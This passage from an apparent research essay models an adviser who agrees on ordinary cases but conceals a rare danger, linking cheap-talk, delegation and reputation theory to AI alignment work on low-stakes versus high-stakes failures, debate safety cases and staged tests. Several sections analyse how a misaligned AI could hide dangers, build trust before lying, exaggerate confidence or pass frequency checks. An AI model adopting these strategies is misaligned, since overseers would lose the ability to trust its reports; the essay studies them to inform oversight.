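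Limiting the expert's choices also reduces protection in the most extreme cases. In the Laplace example, the receiver would want an action of 7.5 if conditions were ten standard deviations from normal. An expert without limits would choose 10, while an expert with the best limit would choose 2.12. The limit reduces the average loss by preventing overreaction to fairly unusual states, which are much more common than states this extreme. A receiver who cared mainly about the rarest events, and trusted the expert's judgement of them, would raise or remove the limit.

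Melumad and Shibano found that when the parties disagree enough, the best rule a receiver can commit to is discontinuous, so the action jumps as the state changes. Permitting a range of actions is therefore not always best. In the inward example with d = 0.3, for instance, the adviser wants the action 0.4θ + 0.3. If the adviser decides freely, the receiver's expected loss is 0.030. If the receiver allows only the actions 0.25 and 0.75, the adviser picks the one closer to what the receiver wants, and the loss falls to 0.021.

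Removing intermediate actions from the adviser's options forces the adviser to respond more strongly to the state than they would like. With a uniform state and a linear bias, this helps the receiver only if the adviser's ideal action changes less than half as much with the state as the receiver's. In the model of catastrophes, the adviser's ideal action changes more than the receiver's, so removing intermediate actions would only hurt the receiver.

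In this inward example, the two-message equilibrium of cheap talk gives the receiver the same loss of 0.021 as committing to two actions, but it fails Gordon's stability test. Commitment secures the outcome because the receiver no longer adjusts to the adviser's last move, so small mistakes about the boundary cannot grow.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a receiver who cannot make payments that depend on what the adviser does. Such a receiver can do no better than choose a set of permitted decisions and let the adviser pick from it. Alonso and Matouschek characterise the best set for any distribution of the state and any bias that varies continuously with the state. Interval delegation, where the permitted set is a single interval, is best when the adviser's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the receiver's.

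An upper limit alone is appropriate when the adviser always wants a higher action than the receiver does. With a constant bias of 0.04 and a uniform state on 0 to 1, the best upper limit is 0.96. It reduces the receiver's loss only slightly, from 0.0016 with no limit to 0.0015, while asking the adviser would give a loss of 0.0132. A limit helps much more when the bias grows with the state, because it restricts the adviser where the disagreement is largest.

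Receivers can seldom bind themselves completely, so Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, consider partial commitment, which they explain through repeated dealings between the parties. They find that when the bias is small, it is best to let the adviser make any decision below a threshold, for any smooth distribution. They also cover cases in which the receiver should leave the adviser no discretion. Outsourcing the decision can be best only if the receiver's power to commit is small enough.

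### When the expert's goal is wrong in the extremes

Deimen and Szalay's expert cares only about matching the action to the state, while the receiver falls short of that match because changing course is costly. Handing over the decision eliminates the shared loss, so people outside the relationship who suffer from a poor response, such as the residents of a polluted coast, would want the expert to decide for any value of a.

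The receiver's choice between asking the expert and handing over the decision depends only on the ratio between their reactions to the state, not on whose goal is sound. If the receiver wants the right action, θ, and the expert overreacts and wants θ/0.75, the messages and the ranking of the two arrangements are the same as before. With Laplace tails, the receiver still does better on average by letting the expert decide, but now the expert makes the mistakes in the extremes, and they grow with the state. At five standard deviations from normal, the expert's action is 6.7 instead of 5.

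An expert's goal can also differ from the receiver's in extreme cases with no sign of it in ordinary ones. Suppose the receiver wants the action to equal the state θ. The expert wants the same when the state is within three standard deviations of its mean, but wants to do nothing beyond that. With a Laplace distribution, about 1.4 per cent of states lie that far out. If the expert decides, the receiver's expected loss from those states is about 0.20 times the variance, a fifth of the loss with no expert.

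Upper limits on the expert's choices do not stop an expert from doing nothing in extreme cases, because inaction is always within the limits. The receiver could forbid inaction, but the expert would then have to act in ordinary cases too, when it is unnecessary. A rule that required action only in extreme cases would work only if the receiver could recognise them without the expert's help. Asking the expert for advice instead of handing over the decision does not solve the problem either if the expert conceals the extreme cases.

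## An adviser who agrees on ordinary cases and conceals a rare one

A receiver who keeps the decision and asks such an expert for advice can take into account what the expert would like to hide, but the example below shows that this helps little. The figures in the example and its variants are original calculations, not results from a published paper.

### The example

In 999 cases out of 1,000, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and both parties want the action to equal the state. In the remaining case, a danger, the receiver's best action is 10 but the adviser wants 0. Losses are squared errors, as before. The receiver knows all of this, but only the adviser knows which case has arisen.

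The receiver's action is always an average of the states in which the adviser might have sent the message, so it is never below 0. When the danger is present, the adviser therefore prefers the lowest action that any message can produce. In every equilibrium with more than one action, the adviser sends the same message when the danger is present as in the lowest ordinary states.

In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser reports every ordinary state above some cutoff t exactly and sends a single message for all the others and the danger. After that message, the receiver's best action is the average of the states behind it, weighted by their probabilities:

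a = (0.999 · t · t/2 + 0.001 · 10) / (0.999t + 0.001).

This action must equal t. If it were lower, an adviser who saw a state just below t would rather claim one just above it. If it were higher, an adviser who saw the danger would switch to the exact report just above t, which would then lead to a lower action. Setting a equal to t gives

0.4995t² + 0.001t = 0.01,

so t is about 0.14. The message raises the probability of danger from 0.1 per cent to only 0.7 per cent, because about 140 ordinary cases share it for every dangerous one. The receiver does 0.14 when the right action is 10.

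An honest adviser who sees 0.05 can't credibly say so, because if the receiver believed the report and chose action 0.05, an adviser who saw the danger would report 0.05 too. The possibility of danger therefore makes advice about calm states less precise, but not advice about states above 0.14, which an adviser hiding the danger wouldn't want to report.

The table compares this equilibrium with two others. In the one with two messages, the boundary between them is at 0.52.

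| | Action in the danger | Loss from ordinary cases | Loss from the danger | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser, or babbling | 0.51 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.173 |
| Two messages | 0.28 | 0.021 | 0.095 | 0.116 |
| Most informative | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.098 |

Advice cuts the total loss by more than two fifths, but 99 per cent of the remaining loss comes from the danger. When the danger occurs, the receiver does worse with the adviser than without one, because a reassuring message leads the receiver to hedge less. With no adviser, the receiver always chooses 0.51, which hedges a little against the danger.

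The receiver responds most weakly to the danger in the most informative equilibrium. The lowest action is an average of the danger and the ordinary states below some boundary. Adding an ordinary state to that group lowers the average only if the state is below the current average, so the average is smallest when it equals the boundary, which happens at t. A receiver who cared mainly about the danger would therefore prefer an adviser who said less about ordinary cases. The difference is modest, though, because an action of 0.51 is almost as inadequate as 0.14, and most of the loss comes from the lack of a warning.

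Making errors in the danger more harmful to the receiver does not produce the warning either. If they are 20 times as harmful as errors elsewhere, the receiver gives the danger 20 times the weight when averaging, and t rises to 0.61. The receiver's action in the danger is still only 0.61, and the adviser can now report only the top two fifths of ordinary states exactly. Once errors in the danger weigh more than about 55 times as much, no informative equilibrium exists, and the receiver takes the same action, at least 1, in every case.

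Ordinary advice becomes more precise when the danger is rarer. If the danger arises once in a million cases, t falls to about 0.004, and the adviser reports almost every ordinary state exactly. The receiver then does almost nothing when the danger does arise.

### Changing what the adviser wants

If the adviser wants an action above 10 in the danger, they can reveal everything. Announcing danger leads to 10, which is closer to what the adviser wants than any action taken in an ordinary case. An adviser who sees an ordinary state would not announce danger, because 10 is far too high for them. If there were several dangers of different severity, an adviser who overreacted to them would exaggerate the milder ones, but the receiver would still learn that there was a danger.

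An adviser who wants too little done about the danger may also report it. If the receiver believes every report, the adviser can bring about an action of 10 by telling the truth or any action up to 1 by lying. Full revelation is possible exactly when the adviser's ideal action in the danger is at least 5.5, halfway between 1 and 10, because the truth is then at least as good for the adviser as any lie. An adviser who wants 60 per cent of the action the danger calls for always reports it, while one who wants 50 per cent conceals it.

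Below 5.5, a milder disagreement can make the advice on ordinary cases worse. An adviser who wants 3 in the danger hides it among the highest ordinary states, because these lead to the actions closest to 3. The receiver's best equilibrium then has only four messages for the ordinary states. Three cover cells of length 0.28, and the top one covers a cell of length 0.17 and is also sent in the danger. The receiver does 0.97 in the danger, which is better than the 0.14 with an adviser who wants 0, but the loss from ordinary cases is nearly seven times as large.

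The danger raises the receiver's response to whichever message includes it. If that message covers the bottom of the range, the response moves towards the ordinary states just above, so the adviser can report those states exactly. If it covers the top, the response moves away from the ordinary states just below, so the next cell down must be long, or advisers who see its higher states would send the top message. When the adviser and receiver agree on ordinary states, every cell below that one is just as long.

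An adviser with the opposite profile wants an action 0.1 too high in every ordinary case but agrees with the receiver about the danger. This adviser reveals the danger exactly, because in ordinary cases they never want an action near 10 and so have no reason to report the danger falsely. Their messages divide the ordinary states into two cells, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The total loss is about 0.031, less than a third of the loss with the adviser who agrees in 999 cases out of 1,000.

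An adviser who always wants an action 4 higher than the receiver does can still give a reliable warning. This adviser can convey nothing about ordinary states, because a bias of 0.25 is enough to make advice about them useless. The warning is reliable because an adviser who sees an ordinary state wants an action of at most 5, which is closer to 0.5, the receiver's response to "no danger", than to 10, the response to a warning.

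| Adviser's ideal action | Receiver's action in the danger | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the state; 0 in the danger | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Equals the state; 3 in the danger | 0.97 | 0.088 |
| Equals the state; 5.5 or more in the danger | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 above the state; 10 in the danger | 10 | 0.031 |
| 4 above the receiver's in every case | 10 | 0.083 |

Agreement on ordinary cases is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for good advice about the rare one. Whether the adviser reveals the rare case depends on the direction and size of the disagreement there, and on how far the right action lies from the actions that ordinary reports can bring about. In these examples that distance is large, so the adviser can have a substantial bias and still give a credible warning. The large distance also means that the earlier formulas for small, gradual disagreement do not apply.

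### Average behaviour and worst cases

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, similarly distinguish average behaviour from worst-case behaviour. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters then, because its developers can keep collecting data and retraining it before its mistakes do anything irreversible. Christiano roughly divides the alignment problem into low-stakes alignment and "handling catastrophes", and starts with the first because he knows how to define it.

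His formal version aims for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

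In the example, ρ is 100, the receiver's loss from doing 0 in the danger. If retraining happens only once every thousand decisions, ρk is 100,000, which is more than the receiver would lose in half a million decisions without an adviser. By this measure the adviser's position is high-stakes, even though the adviser agrees with the receiver 99.9 per cent of the time. If the receiver could correct the adviser after the first concealed danger, the damage would be limited to that one case. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the receiver can recover from it.

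Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, draw the same distinction between low-stakes alignment, which is averaged over many actions, and high-stakes alignment, which includes a small number of worst-case actions. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside a company is safe. Two copies of the system would debate whether its answers are true, and training would reward the copy that people judge to be the winner. The argument is meant to show that the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.

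A limit on the error rate is enough only if disaster would take many wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore place the system in an offline data centre that the developers reset after each task, and they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They say that the argument breaks down in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm, and that with current techniques it is not strong even in low-stakes ones. An adviser that is wrong once in a thousand cases would meet a limit of 0.1 per cent and could still conceal every danger.

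One hope for high-stakes settings is that the errors people fail to catch will tend to be the less serious ones. In the example, the uncaught errors are the serious ones, because the adviser has a motive to mislead only in the dangerous state. The theory doesn't determine which pattern is more likely for trained systems, since that depends on how their errors arise.

Testing is difficult for a related reason. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that the central difficulty is that people can't safely and directly check whether an AI's motivations are safe, since a real test would expose the AI to the options they rely on it to reject. In the example, the advice on ordinary states above 0.14 is identical to that of an adviser with no conflict of interest. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, comes close to the other half of the result when it argues that an AI's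 motivations need to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, whatever else they are like.

### What the example assumes

The receiver in the example knows exactly when the adviser will mislead. If the receiver mistakenly trusted every report, the adviser would report 0 when the danger is present, the receiver would choose 0, and the expected loss would be 0.100 instead of 0.098. Knowing about the conflict helps very little here because the danger is so rare.

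The share of advisers who would conceal the danger matters more. Suppose half would conceal it and half would report it, and the receiver can't tell them apart. The receiver believes any adviser who reports the danger, since nobody gains by raising a false alarm. Advisers who conceal it send the lowest message, which leads to an action of 0.10, and the total loss halves to about 0.049. If only one adviser in ten would conceal the danger, the loss is about 0.010, but the receiver's action is only 0.04 when the danger is concealed.

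*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) describes a similar pattern. In its model, investors don't know whether an analyst's incentives match their own, and any such doubt makes full revelation impossible. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose incentives do match can credibly convey bad news about a stock but never good news. In both models, the credible report is the one a biased adviser would avoid. An honest adviser can warn of the danger but can't fully reassure the receiver that there is none.

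The adviser in the example also can't prove anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the usual division between cheap talk and models of verifiable disclosure, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, work out when verifiable statements lead to full disclosure. They first identify which other states an adviser in each state would like to fake. A sceptical receiver then responds to each statement by assuming a worst case, which is a state consistent with the statement that an adviser in any other consistent state wouldn't want to fake. In the class of games they characterise, full disclosure is possible when the set of states consistent with each statement has a worst case, and the adviser in each state can make a provable statement for which that state is the worst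 case. Their sufficient conditions cover an adviser who wants to seem further from a central state than they are, and one who wants to seem slightly closer to it.

In the example, an adviser who sees the danger wants to pass it off as an ordinary state, but an adviser in an ordinary state never wants to claim danger. The danger is therefore the worst case of any group of states that includes it. If an adviser in an ordinary state can prove that there is no danger, the receiver can treat the absence of proof as a sign of danger and choose 10. Proof that is available only when there is danger does not help, because the adviser would withhold it.

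Proof of safety also has to be available in almost every ordinary case. Suppose the adviser can produce it in 99 per cent of ordinary cases, chosen at random. The ordinary cases without proof still outnumber the dangerous ones by about ten to one, so the receiver chooses 1.36 when proof is missing. At 99.9 per cent, ordinary cases without proof and dangerous cases are about equally common, and the receiver chooses 5.25.

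A penalty for lying would have to be very large to stop the adviser from hiding the danger. Telling the truth about it lowers the adviser's payoff by 100, because the receiver chooses 10 instead of 0. In ordinary cases, having no advice would lower the adviser's payoff by only 0.083 on average. A penalty big enough to deter lies about ordinary states could be thousands of times too small to deter a lie about the danger.

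Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision maker advised by two perfectly informed experts. In the published version (2001), the decision maker consults them in turn. Adding the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. In either case, the experts do not fully reveal what they know unless they can rebut each other in an extended debate.

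Two advisers who both want the receiver to choose 0 when there is danger illustrate the first result. If they speak in turn in that case, the first says that all is calm and the second confirms it. Honesty becomes possible if the receiver questions them separately and chooses 10 whenever their reports conflict, because an adviser who expects the other to announce the danger gains nothing by denying it. But both would do better by agreeing beforehand to conceal the danger, so the arrangement fails if they can coordinate.

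An adviser with the opposite bias is more useful, even one whose advice is otherwise poor. The receiver can ask the adviser who always wants an action 4 higher whether there is a danger, and ask the concealing adviser about everything else. The first adviser has no reason to raise a false alarm, because an action of 10 is further from their ideal than the ordinary action. Once the danger has been ruled out, the second has no reason to mislead. The receiver learns every state exactly, which neither adviser alone could achieve. Krishna and Morgan's result that full revelation requires rebuttal doesn't apply, because the danger here lies far from every ordinary state. The arrangement fails if the first adviser's bias exceeds 4.5, because they would then raise false alarms in the highest ordinary states.

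Finally, the example allows only one exchange, so the receiver has no record of past advice. Follow-up questions don't help much by themselves, since an adviser who sees the danger can answer them just as an adviser in a calm state would. In Kolotilin and Li's (2019) *Relational Communication*, the parties interact repeatedly and can make voluntary payments, which can make the adviser's claims credible. Full revelation is then always possible in equilibrium. But the parties are sometimes jointly better off if the adviser gives a single message for states with a large conflict of interest and some neighbouring states with a small one. This happens when the receiver's ideal action responds much more strongly to the state than the adviser's does. The vagueness restrains a receiver who would otherwise be tempted to act against the adviser's interests.

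The pattern resembles the concealment in the example, but payments would not prevent concealment there. Kolotilin and Li assume that both parties want a higher action in a higher state, an assumption the example violates because the adviser wants 0 in the danger. An honest adviser would pay up to 90.25 to be believed about a state of 0.5 and avoid an action of 10. An adviser who saw the danger would pay up to 99.75 for the same result, and would therefore match any payment the honest adviser was willing to make.

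## What a long record of good advice shows about the rare case

If the adviser in the danger example speaks many times, the receiver can compare past reports with what happened and decide how far to trust the next one. This gives the adviser a reputation to protect, which can make even a hostile adviser honest for a while.

### Friends and enemies

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a receiver doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They face a series of decisions of varying importance. Before each decision the adviser learns a new state and reports it, and afterwards the receiver finds out whether the report was true. The receiver can judge the adviser's motives only by its behaviour, so accurate reports build credibility, and even an enemy has a reason to make them. At some point the enemy gains more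 by using that credibility to deceive the receiver with a lie.

Two decisions are enough to show when that happens. The figures below are original calculations for a simple version of the model. Suppose each state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a friend always reports it truthfully, and the receiver initially assigns probability 0.8 to the adviser being a friend. The receiver's loss is the squared error multiplied by the importance of the decision, and an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses.

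If the receiver thinks that a report is false with probability q, the best action is a distance q from the reported state. An enemy then gains q² times the decision's importance by telling the truth and (1 − q)² times its importance by lying. A lie reveals that the adviser is an enemy, so the receiver ignores all later reports and chooses 0.5, which loses a quarter of the importance of each remaining decision.

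Let the first decision have importance 1 and the second importance X. In the second, the enemy has no reputation left to protect and lies. If every enemy told the truth in the first, the receiver would still expect a lie with probability 0.2 in the second, and the enemy would gain 0.64X there. An enemy who had already lied would gain only 0.25X. Keeping the reputation therefore adds 0.39X to the enemy's gain from the second decision, while lying about the first gains 1. The enemy tells the truth in the first decision if 0.39X is at least 1, so the second must be at least about 2.6 times as important.

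| Importance of the second decision, relative to the first | How often an enemy lies about the first | Belief that the adviser is a friend, after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | Always | 100% |
| 1 | 83% of the time | 96% |
| 2.6 or more | Never | 80% |

A true report is strong evidence that an adviser is a friend if an enemy would have lied in the same situation. If an enemy would also have told the truth and saved the lie for a larger matter, the report is no evidence of friendship. Many receivers start an adviser on small matters and move on to larger ones as the record grows. That policy gives an enemy the best reason to wait, so the early record is least informative.

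The receiver still gains when the enemy waits before misleading them, because the early advice is accurate whatever its motive. If X is 3, the receiver's expected loss over both decisions is 0.48, compared with 1 without an adviser. Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a longer example, in which a board can appoint the same person to a post for five periods. The board initially believes with probability one third that the candidate shares its aims. In equilibrium, a candidate with opposed aims follows the board's preferred policy for three periods, follows it with probability one half in the fourth, and abandons it in the fifth. After seeing the policy followed for three periods, the board still believes with probability one third that the candidate shares its aims, because both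 kinds of candidate would have followed it.

### Known deadlines, noisy records and missing results

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), an adviser and a receiver face twenty decisions, and the adviser knows in advance that the fifth counts five times as much as any other. One adviser in five always tells the truth, while the rest gain by misleading the receiver. In equilibrium, only about 14 per cent of the dishonest advisers tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth decision. If most of them did this, receivers would trust the first four reports and doubt the fifth, so an adviser would gain more by lying early.

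When people played the game, dishonest advisers used this tactic roughly a quarter of the time, and it earned them more than the other strategies Ettinger and Jehiel observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution at the key decision. Ettinger and Jehiel can account for the results by assuming that three quarters of the players ignore how an opponent's behaviour changes over time. Suppose a receiver knows that dishonest advisers lie half the time overall, and assumes that they do so in every period. After four true reports, the receiver's estimate of the probability that the adviser is honest rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the receiver expects a false report at the key decision with probability 0.1. In equilibrium, the probability of a false report at that point is about 0.35.

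Receivers in these models can tell afterwards whether the adviser lied, but real advisers also make honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and find that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being sure of it. For example, suppose that any adviser's information is right nine times in ten, and that an enemy reports the opposite of that information one time in ten. A receiver who initially believes the adviser is a friend with probability 0.8 still believes it with probability 0.69 after seeing a false report.

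Sometimes the advice itself determines which results the receiver sees. In Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), *The Confidence Game*, an AI agent reports how confident it is of completing a task, and the user either pays it to try or does the work herself. She does not know how capable the agent is or whether it is honest, and if she does the work herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. With two tasks in a row, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

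An agent that expects to fail can also report low confidence, so that the user does the task herself and no failure enters the record. Arghal and colleagues find that this happens only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. Warnings can leave a similar gap, because a receiver who takes precautions after an alarm may never learn whether there was a danger, and a false alarm can then look like a success.

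### The arithmetic of records

In Sobel's model, important decisions come up regularly enough that an enemy eventually finds it worthwhile to lie, and the receiver finds out. In the earlier example, the danger arises at random, in one case in 1,000 on average. The chance that no danger arises, and so that an honest adviser raises no alarm, is 37 per cent over 1,000 cases (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and 5 per cent over 3,000.

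A record changes the receiver's beliefs about the adviser only through cases in which an honest adviser and a concealing one would have reported differently. In ordinary cases both give the same report, so no number of these cases changes the odds between them. Suppose that the receiver initially thinks the two kinds equally likely. The effect of an uneventful record then depends on whether the receiver learns the outcomes.

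| Number of cases | Chance that none was a danger | Belief in honesty if the receiver has seen that no danger occurred | Belief in honesty if the receiver knows only that the adviser raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 50% | 5% |

If the receiver can check that no danger occurred, the record doesn't show how the adviser would have reported one. If the receiver can't check, a long silence is evidence against the adviser's honesty, because an honest adviser would probably have had a danger to report by then. A single danger whose outcome the receiver sees shows at once how the adviser reports danger, but if the adviser concealed it, the receiver has already suffered the loss.

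A long record of good advice does help to rule out advisers who mislead in ordinary cases. Suppose that half of all advisers are honest everywhere, 40 per cent mislead everywhere and 10 per cent conceal only the danger. Ordinary cases soon expose those who mislead everywhere, which raises the probability that the adviser is honest from 50 to 83 per cent. It then stays there until a danger arises. A receiver who ranks advisers by accuracy can even prefer the concealing adviser, who is right in 99.9 per cent of cases, to a candid one who gets one ordinary case in a hundred slightly wrong.

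The receiver's reactions to silence or alarms can also distort honest advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) considers an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences but does not want to seem biased towards one option. This gives her a reason to lie, and if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information in equilibrium. An honest adviser may likewise hold back a justified warning if the receiver suspects some advisers of alarmism.

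The receiver could learn faster by staging dangers. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Chen and others to test an AI without revealing whether a task is real. A misaligned AI with imperfect recall that faces enough tests either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. In the danger example, the receiver would learn more from one staged danger that the adviser could not distinguish from a real one than from any number of ordinary cases. An adviser who could tell the difference would report the staged danger.

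### Holding the adviser to known frequencies

A receiver who never learns individual outcomes may still know how often each state occurs, and can require the adviser's reports to match those frequencies. If 40 per cent of cases are high, the adviser must report "high" 40 per cent of the time, but can still lie about which cases are high.

With squared losses, this requirement removes the effect of many biases. Expanding the adviser's loss, (a − θ − b(θ))², gives

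a² − 2a(θ + b(θ)) + (θ + b(θ))².

The required frequencies fix how often each action occurs, so the sum of a² over all cases is fixed. The last term does not depend on the action. The adviser can therefore affect only the middle term, and does best by matching the highest actions to the cases where their own ideal, θ + b(θ), is highest. If that ideal rises with the state, honest reports achieve this match. Honest reporting therefore remains best for an adviser with a constant bias of any size. An adviser with a constant bias of 0.25 can convey nothing in a single exchange, but could report every state truthfully under this requirement.

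In the danger example, the adviser reports the danger if their ideal action there is higher than in the highest ordinary state, where it is 1. An adviser who wants an action of 3 in the danger would therefore report it, although in a single exchange they would do so only if their ideal were at least 5.5. An adviser who wants 0 would still conceal the danger. To meet the required number of alarms, they would raise a false one in an ordinary case near 1, where an action of 10 misses their ideal by 9, instead of by 10 in the danger. A receiver who took the reports at face value would lose 100 in the danger and 81 in the false alarm. The average loss would be 0.18 per case, slightly more than the 0.173 with no adviser.

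The check also depends on counts, which are reliable for common states but not for rare ones. In 3,000 cases, a state that occurs one time in ten should appear about 300 times, give or take 16, while a danger that occurs one time in 1,000 should appear three times, give or take 1.7. Only 37 per cent of runs of 1,000 cases contain exactly one danger, so a rule that required exactly one alarm per 1,000 cases would force an honest adviser to invent or suppress an alarm in most runs.

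A looser rule could require at least one alarm in 3,000 cases, but it would wrongly reject one honest adviser in twenty. A concealing adviser could satisfy it with a single false alarm while hiding three dangers on average. The adviser who wants 3 would also stop being honest after meeting the minimum, because an ordinary report leads to an action closer to 3 than 10 is. The receiver may not know the true rate of danger either. If a past sample of 3,000 cases contains three dangers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per thousand.

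### Limiting what an unknown AI can influence

Fudenberg and Liang use a frequency check of this kind in a model of medical treatment. A designer, who acts as the receiver, knows from past data how often treatment succeeds in each subgroup of patients. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs treatment, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The designer chooses which further patient attributes to show an AI, without knowing how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The AI reports the relationship, and the designer treats a group if, according to the report, at least half of its patients need treatment.

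An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned one tries to harm the designer, but its report must agree with the known success rates and the known distribution of attributes. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need treatment and that an attribute divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this, which yields 0.4 per patient on average. In the same case, a misaligned AI could claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller one does. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the claim agrees with the known success rate. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6. With no AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0.

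The designer can limit this damage by choosing which attributes to reveal. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1 per cent from the other 99 per cent, the AI can get at most 1 per cent of patients treated unnecessarily. To get the larger group treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which would be 49.5 per cent of all patients, not the known 25. If half of all patients need treatment, the AI can make that claim, so it can mislead the designer about either group. Checking the AI's claims against the known frequency therefore constrains it more when that frequency is far from one half.

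Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer should reveal attributes that pick out rare groups with a high need for treatment, and pool everyone else. A designer who is optimistic about the AI gives it enough information to target treatment fully in every subgroup. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, they withdraw the AI's influence one subgroup at a time, starting with those where the known success rate is most lopsided. With enough weight on the worst case, the designer gives the AI no extra information.

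This protection limits how many patients the AI can affect, and in the model every mistake does the same amount of harm. Like a limit on the error rate, it does little good if a few mistakes in the rare group could do most of the damage.

An AI can also pass the check while concealing information. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 needs treatment and that some attribute would identify all of these patients. The AI can report that one in 1,000 needs treatment in every group. This matches the known frequency, and the designer treats nobody. That outcome is no worse than having no AI, because the model assigns no loss to an untreated patient. When failing to act is catastrophic, as in the danger example, the AI can leave the receiver unprotected without reporting any frequency that the receiver could dispute.

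### Threatening to stop listening

If the receiver does learn the state afterwards, they can punish lies. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, start from the saying "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me," under which the receiver trusts every report until the first lie and ignores the adviser from then on. In infinitely repeated games, threats can in principle secure the receiver's best possible outcome, whatever the adviser's bias.

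Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that the receiver would carry out the threat to stop listening after a lie. Both parties would lose by it, so they would prefer to make up and start again, and an adviser who expects this has little to fear from lying. The paper's example is the politician in the television series *Yes Minister*, who cannot dismiss the official he depends on, the only person with the relevant information. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for renegotiation-proof agreements, in which every punishment leaves at least one party unwilling to abandon it. Since the punishment hurts the adviser, that party must be the receiver.

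Their main result is that the receiver then cannot get close to the best possible outcome. If the receiver were already getting nearly that much, only actions close to the receiver's ideal could leave the receiver as well off during a punishment. Those are nearly the actions the adviser faced before the lie, so the punishment would barely hurt the adviser. For a punishment to hurt enough, the receiver has to concede something in normal times. In efficient agreements, the adviser can tell the truth while the receiver chooses a compromise between their two ideal actions.

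The size of the concession depends on the conflict of interest. With Crawford and Sobel's squared losses and a constant upward bias, the receiver does worse as the adviser's bias grows, but still better than with no advice, however large the bias. If the adviser wants the highest possible action, a more variable state hurts the receiver and helps the adviser.

These ideas carry over to the adviser who conceals the danger, although the calculations here are again original. Suppose that the receiver demands honesty and always responds to a danger with 10. This costs the adviser 100 once in 1,000 cases, or 0.1 per case, while being ignored costs only about 0.084 per case. The adviser would therefore be better off ignored, and the threat to stop listening cannot deter concealment, however patient the adviser is. Being ignored is worse for the adviser than honesty only if the danger is rarer than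 about one case in 1,200. At one in 10,000, being ignored costs about 0.073 more per case than honesty, but concealing a danger saves 100 immediately. For the threat to work, the adviser would have to expect some 1,400 future cases and value them as highly as the present one.

A compromise does better, in which the receiver responds to a reported danger with an action y below 10. The adviser then loses 0.001y² per case on average. To punish a lie, the receiver can act on vaguer reports in ordinary cases for a while and respond to dangers with the full 10. Both parties lose the same amount per case, L, from the vagueness, because they agree on ordinary cases. The adviser can limit their loss during the punishment to about L by continuing to conceal dangers, so the punishment deters lying only if L is more than 0.001y². The receiver will carry out the punishment only if L is no more than their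 normal loss, 0.001(10 − y)². Both conditions can hold only if y is below about 5.

At that limit, the receiver's loss is about 0.025 per case, a quarter of the loss in a single exchange with the same adviser. The receiver still responds only half as strongly as it should to the danger. The bargain also requires that the receiver knows what the adviser wants, discovers every concealed danger, survives it, and has enough cases left afterwards for a punishment to matter.

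## How people and trained language models behave in the sender's role

The results so far assume that both sides play an equilibrium. Laboratory subjects and language models both depart from it, usually by revealing more than they would in equilibrium.

### People in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had subjects play Crawford and Sobel's game. Advisers conveyed less information when their preferences diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts. But their messages revealed more about the state than they would in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more. Average payoffs were still very close to those in that equilibrium.

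Advisers tend to convey the extra information by adding some amount to the true state and reporting the sum, so a receiver who knows roughly how much they add can subtract it. According to *numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of cheap talk experiments have produced little or no evidence that advisers divide the states into cells. Exaggeration of this kind is as unstable as the job applicant's in Farrell and Rabin's example. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two advisers each knew their own preferences but not the other's. Both exaggerated consistently, and by more as the experiment went on.

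### Experiments in which the conflict varies with the state

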